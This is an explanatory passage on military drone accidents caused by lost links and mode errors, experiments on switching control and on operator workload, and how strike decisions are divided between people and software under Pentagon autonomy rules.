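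The throttle lever had no effect during the 15 seconds without an uplink, but its position would take effect as soon as live control returned, as it does when a pilot switches off the altitude hold. The crew therefore had to have the lever set correctly before control returned, without knowing when that would be.

Reaper launch and recovery crews had two standard ways to prepare for that moment. They could push the lever to full power to match the lost-link logic. Or they could switch off the ground data terminal, which carries the direct radio link, so that the aircraft could not reconnect and would continue under its autopilot. Crews discussed these steps in the briefing before every departure or arrival. In any go-around, the sensor operator also had to check that the pilot's throttle and pitch controls were set for a climb.

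The Kanoya crew did none of this in time. The investigators concluded from the recordings that the crew saw the aircraft going around but did not realise it had entered lost-link logic. This mistake should not have affected the throttle setting, since an ordinary go-around also requires full power. The cockpit transcript shows that the pilot knew he could disconnect the ground terminal in an emergency.

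The accident board found that the loss of the uplink just after touchdown and the crew's response caused the accident. The pilot did not carry out the go-around procedure, and the sensor operator did not verify the throttle and pitch. The board also listed three contributing factors: poor conditions for the radio link, the crew's failure to act on the warnings, and the pilot's excessive pitch command after the stall, which raised the nose so steeply that it made the stall worse.

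The radio link had given trouble every day of the crew's deployment. General Atomics, the manufacturer, later tested eight parts of the aircraft's uplink system and found one faulty part, an antenna cable with a damaged connector. Maintenance staff had replaced that cable only ten days earlier. The fault forced the crew to use an antenna arrangement less suitable for landing. On the ground, the data terminal was misaligned and its fibre-optic connection to the station was degraded. The company could not work out how the uplink came back.

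The board explained how the rule for returning control worked but did not count it as a cause or a contributing factor. That omission is relevant to whether the board blamed the crew fairly, and it leaves open whether a different rule would have saved the aircraft.

### When cutting the link is the mistake

Switching off the ground terminal was one of the two correct responses at Kanoya. Seven months earlier, in Victorville, California, another Reaper crew had done the same thing and ruined the landing, if not the whole aircraft.

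On 18 January 2023, a contractor's crew was taking off on a test flight of a Reaper. A gauge that measures the wing's angle to the airflow had been giving a false reading since before take-off, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. As the aircraft reached take-off speed, warnings began to flash and the sensor operator called for the crew to abort. When it left the ground, the pilot ordered the sensor operator to "Kill the GDT" (ground data terminal). The aircraft rose no higher than 18 feet, hit the runway and veered off it. The damage came to about $16.1 million.

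The investigators recreated the flight in a simulator with the link left on. The aircraft still stalled and landed hard, but the crew could control it until it stopped on the runway. They concluded that cutting the link was the main cause of the accident, which Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* classes as pilot error.

In both cases, the danger was in taking control away from whichever was flying the aircraft well, the pilot or the lost-link logic. At Kanoya, the lost-link logic had a healthy aircraft climbing away, and the risk was in returning control to the crew while their throttle was at idle. At Victorville, the uplink was working and the pilot had live control, but he gave it up within a few feet of the ground. A crew has only seconds to judge which should have control. The 2017 accident shows that cutting the link helps only if the route stored on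 board is the right one.

### Rules for returning control

Giving the pilot control as soon as the link returns lets the crew turn at once if they see that the emergency mission is taking the aircraft into a storm or towards other traffic. It also requires no extra button or message. However, the pilot's controls may be in positions that made sense before the link failed but are now dangerous.

One alternative is to keep the aircraft under its lost-link logic until the pilot accepts control. At Kanoya this would have had little downside, because the aircraft was already climbing and the crew could have let it continue while they worked out what had happened. Without this option, the crew can refuse control only by switching off the ground terminal, a crude method that leaves them unable to command the aircraft at all.

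Requiring the crew to accept control would also have drawbacks. A pilot who forgot to accept might move the stick and think the aircraft was faulty. On a poor link, the crew might have to accept control repeatedly, and would soon do it by reflex. If the Kanoya pilot had pressed an "accept" button as soon as the warning cleared, with the lever still at idle, the aircraft would probably have crashed in the same way.

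Asking for a pilot's consent before handing over control doesn't protect the aircraft if the pilot doesn't know what the controls are about to do. Crews have lost aircraft after taking control deliberately. In one Reaper accident investigated by the U.S. Air Force, a launch and recovery crew took over at 14,000 feet in a planned handover. The crew was supposed to complete a checklist first. The aircraft immediately went into reverse thrust, slowed to 75 knots and stalled. In another case, a pilot in Africa switched a Reaper from automatic to manual control and its thrust fell. He could probably have saved it by adjusting the throttle within 18 seconds, but he gave priority to an emergency radio call, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*.

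A second possibility is to return control only when both the uplink and the downlink are working. This might have saved a Predator that the U.S. Air Force lost on 8 March 2016. The pilot's controls froze just as the aircraft lost its link, so the crew transferred control to the sensor operator's seat. At that seat, the lever that had zoomed the camera now controlled the throttle, and it was set to idle. Both links returned for a few seconds, long enough for the crew to see the aircraft flying its emergency mission, and then dropped out again.

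The uplink soon came back, but the downlink didn't. The aircraft left the emergency mission and turned back to its earlier heading, while the crew assumed that both links were dead and that it was on its way home. With the airspeed hold on and the throttle at idle, it descended until it hit the ground. The drawback of requiring both links is that a crew could no longer help an aircraft whose only fault was a broken transmitter.

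That accident board criticised the checklist for omitting the step of matching the throttle settings before the crew changed seats. By 2023 the Reaper's launch and recovery crews had a matching procedure and rehearsed it in briefings, yet an experienced crew at Kanoya still missed it. This is a good reason to have the software do the matching. The aircraft could keep its current engine power until the pilot moved the lever to the corresponding position, and only then respond to the lever. At Kanoya, the engine would have stayed at full power even with the lever at idle.

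Matching would delay a pilot who really wanted idle at once, for example because a vehicle was on the runway ahead. The pilot would have to push the lever forward before pulling it back, and might forget to. Designers could add an emergency command that skipped the matching, but a frightened pilot might use it in the situation that the matching was meant for.

The software could also finish the climb before it returned control. The Kanoya aircraft would then have reached its initial lost-link altitude, where the crew would have had more time and height to correct a wrong setting. But nobody on the ground could have steered it away from another aircraft during the climb.

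A milder option is to return control in a mode that keeps some automation on. Much like the Reaper, the Falcon 8+, a small civil drone, stops its link-loss procedure when the link returns and goes to whatever mode the pilot has selected. Topcon therefore advises pilots not to select Manual during a link loss. In Height or GPS mode, the drone controls its own height while the pilot gets used to flying it again. On a Reaper, the equivalent would be to return control with the altitude and airspeed holds on. But a pilot who is landing by hand has switched those off on purpose, so the software would have to turn them back on, and the pilot would need to notice the change.

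## Why do changes of mode cause accidents?

At Kanoya, the throttle lever stayed at idle, but its effect changed when the aircraft's mode changed.

A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator thinks is active but is wrong in the mode the machine is actually in. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in a book on human error, treats it as a joint failure of person and machine. It happens only when the operator loses track of the mode and the machine responds differently to the same input in different modes.

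*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, lists three ways operators can lose track of modes: they may misidentify the current mode, misunderstand how it behaves, or fail to predict the next one. A bigger label on the screen only helps them identify the current mode.

Over time, relying on automation makes these errors more likely and harder to correct. Pilots who mostly watch the automation become less engaged and intervene too late, which researchers call being "out of the loop". Pilots who rarely steer by hand also lose the skill to do it when they have to take over.

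Drone crews have long had this kind of trouble. In *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, Williams (2006) examined three recurring control problems: the automation of flight control, the transfer of control between stations, and an inconsistent relation between the controls and the aircraft's movement. The third affected pilots who stood outside and watched the aircraft as they flew it.

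### Nevada, 5 December 2012: a fault that came and went

The Reaper that crashed in Nevada responded correctly to every command it received, but the pilot's throttle at the ground control station was faulty. The day before, contractors had converted the station from Predator to Reaper use, which included calibrating the throttle. According to the U.S. Air Force, tests by General Atomics showed that a technician could produce the fault by pushing the lever fully forward during steps that required it to be fully back. The lever then worked properly at both ends of its travel but commanded full reverse thrust, which is meant for slowing down on the runway, at every position in between.

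Several people missed the fault. The lead technician signed off the station without properly checking the pilot's throttle. The pilot had asked a colleague to run the set-up checklists to give himself more time to prepare for the mission. The colleague did this alone, two and a half hours before the crew arrived, and did not complete the throttle check. The pilot then skipped that checklist. Investigators later watched an experienced crew complete the whole preflight process in 13 minutes.

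The mission crew took control at 01:59 UTC, and the fault did not show for about an hour. The aircraft's software ignores the throttle lever while the altitude hold is on, so the wrong command had no effect until the pilot switched the hold off and pulled the lever back.

| Stage | Altitude hold | Airspeed hold | Throttle lever | Engine | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving 26,000 feet, 02:58 | Off | On | Fully forward | Forward thrust | Normal descent; speed rises to 143 knots |
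| Pilot tries to slow down | Off | On, then off | Pulled back | Full reverse | Nose drops to 15 degrees down; stall protection later pushes it down again |
| Levelling at 12,000 feet | On | On | Ignored | Forward thrust | Aircraft flies normally; an unfamiliar engine-power warning appears |
| Crew tries to clear the warning | Off | On | Back | Full reverse | Nose drops to 15 degrees down |
| At 10,950 feet | On | On | Ignored | Forward thrust | Aircraft flies normally; the warning appears again |
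| Climbing to 12,000 feet | Off | On | Fully forward | Forward thrust | Normal climb |
| Levelling off | Off | On, then off | Pulled back, then fully forward | Full reverse, then forward | Nose drops; pilot commands "landing configuration", nearly stalls, and recovers with full power |
| Second attempt, 03:07 | Off | On, then off | Pulled back, then fully forward | Full reverse, then forward | Nose drops; pilot suspects the airspeed hold |
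| Descending from 13,220 feet | Off | Off | 96 percent | Full reverse | Aircraft stalls at 68 knots |

The engine went into reverse five times in about 12 minutes. Each time, switching on the altitude hold or pushing the lever fully forward fixed the problem, so the crew kept recovering the aircraft without learning what had gone wrong.

The clearest symptom, the nose dropping, also misled the pilot about the cause. Reverse thrust slowed the aircraft, so the airspeed hold lowered the nose. The pilot hadn't commanded this and thought the autopilot was at fault. His "landing configuration" command switched off the airspeed hold and the stall protection. He later switched the hold back on, saw the nose drop again when he pulled back the throttle, and switched it off for good. Both functions that had kept the aircraft above its stall speed were now off.

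The warning that the crew tried to clear was another side effect. It appeared when the engine's measured torque passed through zero as the propeller changed from reverse to forward thrust. The pilot tried to clear it by switching off the altitude hold, which put the engine back into reverse. When the warning appeared a second time, the crew did not notice that it was new.

The displays gave the crew little help. The only sign of reverse thrust was the word "BETA" in small white letters at the side of the main display. Crews routinely see it during take-off and landing, but mission crews rarely do either. The lower display showed thrust from 0 to 100 percent, with no negative values. It also listed engine readings in a table of numbers, which made trends hard to see. Nothing showed how quickly the aircraft was losing speed, which a pilot on board might have felt.

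The last mistake was the closest to a mode error. With both holds off, the nose settles at an angle called the pitch trim, which the pilot sets. The trim was still set at 3 degrees nose-up from an earlier climb. The pilot pushed the nose 6 degrees down to descend but did not change the trim, so the nose rose again. With the airspeed hold on, the autopilot would have lowered the nose as the speed fell. According to the investigators, the pilot was probably adjusting settings on the lower display and did not notice how fast the speed was dropping. The aircraft stalled at 03:09:41, lost its link 12 seconds later and hit the ground at 03:10:30.

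This pilot was an instructor with 885 hours on the Reaper, but mission pilots fly mainly through the autopilot, so his total hours are a poor measure of his practice in flying by hand. The board's president raised a concern about mission pilots' skill with the stick, which he called perishable without repetition. In the previous 30 days, the pilot had flown 12 hours and the instructor sitting with him had flown two.

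The evidence that skill loss is a cause is still circumstantial. The president listed it as an additional area of concern, separate from the three causes, which were the wrongly set throttle, the skipped checklists, and the pilot stalling the aircraft without recognising that it was in reverse thrust. A pilot with better manual flying skills might have watched the airspeed and set the trim, but the engine would still have gone into reverse for no apparent reason.

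### Grand Forks, 6 August 2021: changing the height but not the route

The Grand Forks accident involved a Global Hawk, an aircraft that no one can fly by hand. It had been in the air for nearly 14 hours when the mission crew's workstations locked up, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The aircraft then headed home on a stored route, as designed.

The mission pilot was supposed to cut the station's link to the aircraft promptly so that it could descend and land by itself. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*, the pilot had not done so by the time the aircraft reached the initial approach fix. The aircraft therefore did not descend as planned and switched to its missed-approach route, the stored path for a go-around. The pilot cut the link only after the aircraft had passed the final approach fix.

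A launch and recovery pilot then connected to the aircraft, with an instructor assisting, but took too long to set up the workstation. The aircraft needed a new route, but the pilot sent an altitude override, which changed its height and left it on the missed-approach route. It reached the final approach fix again about 4,000 feet too high, and neither the pilot nor the instructor noticed.

An aircraft descending at 3 degrees, a common angle for a landing approach, needs about 12.5 nautical miles to lose 4,000 feet. The Global Hawk did not have enough distance left to descend. It began an approach, overshot the base and crashed in a farm field 6.8 miles north of the runway. Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force lost an aircraft that had cost about $64 million.

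The altitude override was a valid command, and would have been reasonable if the aircraft had only needed to change height. But the pilot and instructor did not know the missed-approach logic, which required them to start a new route after the aircraft crossed the final fix for the second time. In the NASA paper's terms, they did not understand how the mode behaved or what it would do next, and they could not have learned this from a label reading "missed approach".

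The accident board's president blamed the pilot's choice of commands and the instructor's failure to step in, and found that the mission pilot's delay and the workstation lockup had contributed significantly. The cause of the lockup is less certain. The mission pilot had requested several detailed status reports within a minute, and the logged time of the lockup matched those requests. The requests may have caused the lockup and, through it, the pilot's loss of control of the aircraft. No written procedure covered making so many requests at once.

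### Edwards, 6 December 1999: a take-off command after landing

In pre-programmed flight, a planner can make the equivalent of a mode error long before takeoff. RAND's *Innovative Development*, a history of the Global Hawk's test programme, describes a prototype that returned early to Edwards Air Force Base in California because of a temperature problem in its electronics bay. The order to return switched it to a contingency plan, and heavy air traffic around the base meant it had to use a secondary one for landing and taxiing.

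The aircraft landed normally and stopped. It then accelerated along the runway, turned right as it would have done after take-off, and ended up in the desert with its nose in the sand. Nobody had validated the taxi commands in that plan.

News reports gave two explanations for the Global Hawk accident. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* quotes the Air Force as saying the aircraft was "mistakenly commanded" to taxi at 155 knots (287 km/h), and puts the damage at $5.3 million. Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, reported that the accident board had blamed a software glitch. Three days later, a headline in the newsletter *Inside the Air Force*, quoted in a RAND footnote, cited "faulty mission preparation".

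These accounts are compatible if the 155-knot command was part of the stored plan, as RAND's version implies. The aircraft did receive a mistaken command, and its software carried it out. "Commanded" would then refer to the stored plan, not to a pilot typing in the speed after landing, and "software glitch" would refer to the error in that plan, not to a malfunction of the flight computer. RAND doesn't say whether a planner entered the wrong speed or the planning software produced it. In either case, preflight checks should have caught it.

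The planners had too much work to check everything well. A single mission took weeks or months to plan, partly because the Air Force's planning software was not designed for long flights with hundreds of waypoints. The test staff were working on five or more missions at a time. One overworked squadron said afterwards that it had expected planning to break down.

Contingency plans add to this work because each one needs checking, even though the aircraft will probably never use it. If a mission has four points where the aircraft might turn back and three landing plans for each, planners have to check 12 possible endings. The crew will see at most one of them, probably when something else has already gone wrong.

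After the accident, the programme changed its validation procedures and stopped all test flights until March 2000.

### Experiments on switching control

Accident reports cover only the flights that went wrong, so they cannot show whether switching modes usually helps or harms. Experiments can test this, but most participants have not been military crews.

In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) tested a wheeled robot with two modes. The operator could drive it with a joypad or click a point on a map for it to drive to by itself. Depending on the trial, the operator, the software or both could switch modes. The software switched when the robot was making much less progress towards its goal than expected, unless the robot was reversing, because the operator might be backing it out of a corner.

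In the first experiment, 16 people, mostly male students in their early twenties, took a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one area, the researchers added noise to its laser sensor, which made the robot worse at driving itself. In another, they gave the operator puzzles about rotated shapes, which made manual driving harder.

The second experiment used a real robot in a university building and had 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in earlier work. They had to find casualties and hazard signs and mark them on a floor plan. Stuffed animals represented the casualties, with a meerkat for a living person and a teddy bear for a dead one.

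| Experiment | Who could switch modes | Average time | Workload, out of 100 | Switches per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | Operator | 418.5 seconds | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulated robot | Software | 392.3 seconds | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulated robot | Both | 374.2 seconds | 33.2 | 13.6, of which software made 1.3 |
| Real robot | Nobody; manual driving only | 366.3 seconds | 38.9 | None |
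| Real robot | Operator | 327.9 seconds | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real robot | Both | 349.5 seconds | 29.9 | 15.1, of which software made 3.4 |

The simulated results seem to favour letting software switch modes, but practice could explain much of the difference, because the same people had done the operator-only trials in the same maze seven months earlier. The second experiment varied the order of the trials to avoid this problem. Operators finished 38 seconds faster when they could switch modes than when they could only drive manually, and they found the work easier. Letting the software switch modes as well had no clear added benefit.

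Chiou and colleagues blame a "conflict for control". For example, an operator might drive up to a hazard sign to read it. The software's only programmed goal was to get the robot to the middle of the room, so it would class this as poor driving and switch to autonomous mode. The operator would then switch back. Trials in which the software switched modes more often took longer, perhaps because the conflict wasted time, or perhaps because the software intervened more often for people who were already doing badly.

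The conflict could easily occur on a military drone, because it arises whenever software misjudges what the operator is trying to do. The times and workload scores are harder to apply to drones. A ground robot can stop while its operator thinks, and these operators were busy throughout a six-minute trial. A Reaper crew may watch an autopilot for hours and then have to take over in seconds. Military crews also have far more training, though the Nevada case shows that they may have had little recent practice.

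In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, supervise simulated drones that were inspecting buildings. The pilots wore a headset that showed a miniature city with the drones flying around it. Each drone flew itself, but the pilot could redraw its route or fly one drone at a time by hand. When a drone's satellite navigation failed in the simulation, it stopped and needed the pilot's help.

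Each pilot did three seven-minute sessions, with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped, and why. They scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Drones | Awareness of the drones' status | Awareness of mission progress | Workload, out of 10 | Points inspected per drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
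| 10 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 5.8 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 6.3 | 32.1 |

Most of the loss of awareness came between 5 and 10 drones, although each drone did almost as much work at 10 as at 5. The fleet's total output kept rising, from about 200 points to 380 and then 480. A commander who looked only at output would have concluded that the pilots were coping well, although they knew much less about which drones were in trouble.

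With five drones, the pilots adjusted routes to finish the job sooner, but with 15 they mostly waited for alerts. One said that with a large fleet his priority was "to keep everyone safe". Another would be comfortable flying five but would fly 15 only in a simulator.

Six pilots are too few for precise estimates, and the scores for 10 and 15 drones are too close to tell apart. Xu and colleagues did not test military missions, emergencies or long periods of supervision. Their drones could hover while waiting for help, which a fixed-wing aircraft cannot do. Military crews may therefore reach their limit with fewer aircraft, particularly if a decision about one aircraft takes several minutes.

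### How many drones can one person supervise?

A common estimate of the number of drones one person can handle uses two times. The neglect time is how long a drone can safely fly without attention, and the interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. The estimate is:

number of drones = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator has time for 180 ÷ 30 + 1 = 7 drones. While the first drone flies alone, the operator can deal with six others, and the "+ 1" counts the first drone.

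This is a best case because it assumes that the operator works without a break and that each drone needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. If the operator first takes 15 seconds to work out what a drone is doing, the interaction time rises to 45 seconds and the result falls to five.

Several drones may also need help at once. If both times vary randomly around the same averages of 180 and 30 seconds, a standard queueing calculation (with exponentially distributed times) shows that a drone waits an average of about 48 seconds for the operator to start helping when there are seven drones, about 25 seconds when there are five, and about 10 seconds when there are three. The right number of drones per operator therefore depends on how long a drone can safely wait.

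Simultaneous emergencies are worse. If jamming affects all seven drones at once and each needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention, the last one waits three minutes. If none can safely wait more than a minute, the operator can save only the first three, which wait 0, 30 and 60 seconds. At Kanoya, the crew had 15 seconds to set the throttle before the uplink returned. An operator spending 30 seconds on another aircraft could have missed all 15 seconds.

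Xu and colleagues chose their fleet sizes with an equivalent formula, dividing the average time between the starts of two consecutive interactions with the same drone by the average length of an interaction. In trials with three pilots, redrawing a route took about 51 seconds, taking manual control about 38 (including five to understand the situation), and launching a recharged drone five. Allowing for how often each task arose, a drone needed about 25 seconds of attention every 263 seconds, which gives a fleet of 10.6 drones.

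The researchers treat this as an upper limit, because real radio delays, poor video and greater risk would make each interaction longer and interventions more frequent. They consider 5 to 10 drones more practical. Their results support the lower end of that range for any job where the operator must know the state of each aircraft.

### What would help?

In Nevada, a clearer display with a prominent warning of reverse thrust in flight would have revealed the fault the first time it appeared. A plain mode label would have helped much less, because the pilot could already see which holds were on but misread their effects. It would be more useful to show what the next change of mode will do, for example that switching off the altitude hold will put the engine into full reverse. At Grand Forks, a display comparing the aircraft's height with the planned height at the next fix could have revealed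 the 4,000-foot error.

Displays can also demand too much attention. An early version of Xu and colleagues' system automatically centred, rotated and zoomed the map on whichever drone the pilot selected. This let pilots take over faster, but they said they lost track of the rest of the mission. The final version zoomed more gently and showed the drone's mode the same way on every display. A warning also works only if the crew takes it in, as Kanoya's red "uplink-LOST" message showed.

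Matching the throttle lever to the engine's power before a handover could have helped at Kanoya, but it would not have been enough in Nevada, where a lever at 96 percent looked right but commanded full reverse. The software would have to compare the station's command with what the engine was doing, and keep the altitude hold on if they differed widely. It would also have to keep checking after the handover, because the pilot sometimes switched off the hold with the lever fully forward and pulled the lever back later.

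A checklist can do some of this more cheaply, if someone completes it. The Nevada investigators found no Reaper-wide rule for how one crew should set up a station for another, or how to mark a station as ready. Only some squadrons had their own written procedures. A short throttle check by the pilot about to fly would be a sensible minimum, even if a colleague has already done one.

Fewer modes would give crews less to learn and fewer chances to confuse one mode with another, but modes usually exist because someone needed them. Global Hawk's designers intended it to be fully autonomous, and one operator told RAND that the designers expected people to use it like a "wind-up toy". Test crews soon learned to "trick" the aircraft into photographing targets that were not in its plan, because users valued that flexibility. Removing modes can also hide complexity without reducing it. The pilots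 at Grand Forks had only a few commands to choose from, but they didn't know the missed-approach logic behind them.

Letting software make fewer, better-timed switches might work as well as removing modes. In the simulated maze, operators reported the lowest workload when only the software could switch modes, which it did about three times per trial. But they could not overrule it, a restriction few pilots would accept on an armed aircraft. The real-robot experiment showed that such software can badly misjudge an operator's intentions.

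The most direct remedy for lost skill is to practise manual flight in the conditions where crews would need it. A Reaper mission pilot should practise with the satellite delay, with the holds off and with a fault to diagnose at the same time. A simulator is the safest place for this, since practising stalls with a two-second delay could cause a crash. Crews may need more practice as automatic landing removes one of the few times they still fly by hand.

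Because Global Hawk pilots have no manual flight to practise, they need to rehearse the rarely used parts of the automation, such as a second missed approach or a workstation that freezes on the way home. Rehearsal would not be enough for plans like the one at Edwards, because the crew may have no time to stop a bad command once the aircraft begins to carry it out. Before the flight, planners would have to simulate every contingency plan, including the taxi back from the runway.

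## How much of a strike is left to the machine?

A drone's flight mode determines who steers the aircraft, but not who decides to attack. A Reaper can take off, follow a route and land by itself while people make every decision about its missiles. Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine automate less of the flight but more of the strike. A pilot flies the drone by hand almost all the way, and onboard software steers it through the last seconds.

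How much of an attack people control depends on who chooses the target, who authorises the attack, when a person last makes a decision, and whether anyone can still call it off.

### Five ways to divide a strike

On the MQ-9 Reaper, people make all of these decisions. The crew, an intelligence analyst or soldiers on the ground pick out a target, usually using live video. A commander, or a controller working with the soldiers, clears the attack, and the pilot fires. If the missile follows the crew's laser, the sensor operator can still move the laser off the target after launch, for instance because a child has walked into view. The operator has very little time to do this, because the missile often flies for less than half a minute and the satellite delay uses up about two seconds of that.

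A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles until it has a target, then destroys itself in the attack. An operator typically watches its video, picks the target and orders the dive, and some models accept an abort command during the dive. The people who choose the target may be somewhere else. Defence Industry Europe's *British troops trial first AI-enabled ground-to-air strike chain in Kenya* describes an exercise in which a ground robot identified an armoured target and sent the data to battlegroup command. This triggered a strike by an HX-2, a loitering munition made by Helsing.

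If the enemy jams the uplink during the dive, the munition follows its lost-link procedure. If it is programmed to continue, the operator can no longer call off the strike once the jamming starts.

People choose the target and authorise the attack before launching a one-way drone at fixed coordinates. The drone then flies a stored route and hits whatever is there. Calling off the attack would require a long-range link, and Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* notes that a satellite terminal is not worth fitting to the cheaper models. Even a direct radio link as good as the Reaper's would cover only the start of a long flight.

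Terminal guidance is onboard steering to a target during the last part of an attack. A small drone with terminal guidance has a pilot, who often wears goggles that show the view from its camera (first-person view, or FPV). The pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link works, and the drone heads for it even if the link then fails. The pilot therefore chooses the target, with or without a commander's approval, but may be unable to reverse that choice.

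In the last design, people draw an area on a map and choose the kinds of target the drone should look for. Software then selects a particular target inside the area and attacks it, so people authorise a kind of attack without knowing exactly what the drone will hit. Art Stout of Teledyne FLIR, who described scripts that control how a drone responds to what it finds, told Inside Unmanned Systems that an operator can also rank targets beforehand.

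| Design | Who chooses the target | Who authorises the attack | Last human decision | Can people call it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | Crew, analysts or soldiers on the ground | Commander or ground controller | Firing, or holding the laser on the target | Yes before firing; briefly afterwards with a laser-guided missile |
| Loitering munition with an abort command | Operator or command post | Operator or commander | The decision not to abort | Yes, while the link works |
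| One-way drone with fixed coordinates | Planner | Commander | Launch | Usually not |
| Piloted drone with terminal guidance | Pilot | Pilot or commander | Selecting the target on the screen | Only if the link survives and the drone accepts the command |
| Drone that selects a target in an area | Software, within limits that people set | Whoever orders the mission | Launch, or the decision not to intervene | Only if someone is watching over a working link |

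### From the last decision to the impact

The longer a weapon flies after the last human decision, the more the target's surroundings can change. This flight time is the distance the weapon covers divided by its speed.

Shahed-type drones, the Iranian-designed one-way drones that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities, typically fly at about 185 km/h, according to World Defence News' *Sweden to start testing Kreuger 100 interceptor drone* (2025). At that speed, a drone takes 4 hours and 52 minutes to reach a target 900 km away, though newer jet-powered versions are faster. A reasonable speed for a small drone is 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the approximate speed of a Swedish test drone in Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). At that speed, a pilot who selects a target 1 km away would make the last decision 50 seconds before impact. The Swedish drone covered 5 km, which takes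 at least 4 minutes and 10 seconds.

The table also shows how far a person walking at 5 km/h and a car travelling at 50 km/h would get in that time. The 900 km and 1 km distances are examples.

| Case | Distance | Time since the last decision | Person on foot | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | 1 km | 50 seconds | 69 metres | 690 metres |
| Drone that selects its target, from launch | 5 km | 4 minutes 10 seconds | 350 metres | 3.5 km |
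| One-way drone with fixed coordinates | 900 km | 4 hours 52 minutes | 24 km | 240 km |

In nearly five hours, a convoy can leave a depot, a factory's day shift can arrive, or a ceasefire can begin. A drone with no link will still fly to its coordinates. Much less can change in 50 seconds, but a bus can pull up beside a military truck, or soldiers can surrender. Terminal guidance also follows a moving target, so a truck can't escape by driving away, but it may have reached a crowded street by the time the drone catches it.

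These times start at the decision, but the information behind it may be much older. If planners chose the coordinates from a picture taken the day before, the latest information anyone has about the target is almost 29 hours old at impact. An FPV pilot sees the target while selecting it, so the information is as recent as the decision.

A drone that selects its own target has up-to-date pictures, but the people who launched it may not have seen them. Whether newer pictures make up for the delay between launch and strike depends on what the software can recognise. It may detect that a launcher has moved but fail to recognise that the people now standing around it are farmers.

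Delay can also be part of a design that works well. The Kyiv Independent describes a test of two drones by Shield AI, an American company, and its Ukrainian partner Iron Belly. A V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed the practice target, a civilian car, and the route to it. It sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone called the D4, which used them to find the car. Rain blurred the D4's camera and it went off course for some 20 minutes, but the operators did not intervene and it eventually reached the car. The recovery was impressive on a test range, but 20 minutes off course over a town would be a good reason to abort, and the operators would need both a link to the drone and a rule for when to use it.

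### What the Pentagon means by an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense first issued its rules for such weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The version that replaced it, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has three main categories.

A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Software may find and track possible targets, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon in its final approach. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but is designed to let operators stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

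Supervised autonomous weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, according to the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Adding an abort button to a weapon that selects its own targets therefore does not make it semi-autonomous. The term "semi-autonomous" also has different meanings for weapons and for flight, so a drone that flies a stored route from start to finish can still be a semi-autonomous weapon.

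The categories depend on who selects the target, not on how long ago it was selected. A one-way drone that flies for five hours to coordinates chosen by a person is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if nobody can stop it. A drone that picks a vehicle to attack four minutes after launch is autonomous, even if a pilot is watching. This distinction makes sense if the main worry is a machine choosing whom to attack, but it is much less helpful for judging whether the people in charge could still react to a change on the ground. The directive addresses that separately, stating that weapons should complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intended, and should otherwise stop or seek further input.

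The phrase "specific target groups" is open to interpretation. An operator who selects "the three launchers in this field" has clearly chosen a group, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead selects "any launcher in this district", the software determines which objects fit that category, and the weapon appears to be autonomous. Many orders would fall between these two.

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive regulates these weapons without banning any particular one. The US Department of Defense's 2012 version let human-supervised weapons select targets other than people when defending crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. It also said that if communications with an armed drone failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on board could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

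The directive's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon refers to an "operator" where the old one referred to a "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the change was less alarming than it looked.

A larger revision is under way. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports the order and argues for a new definition that would treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

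The Kenya exercise shows why that might matter. A ground robot identified the target, people at a command post handled the data, and a separate drone attacked. If someone at the command post selected the target, the drone was a semi-autonomous weapon, even though that person may have known little beyond what the robot had sent. A definition based only on the drone would not distinguish a commander who studied the target from one who approved a suggestion within seconds.

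Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms, because people routinely use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous" interchangeably. The update was still pending when the article appeared in July 2026, so a newer text may change the 2023 definitions. A bill in Congress, Senator Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

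### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Both sides in the war have been working since at least mid-2023 on drones that can recognise images, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). In June 2025, the institute did not think such drones had transformed the fighting.

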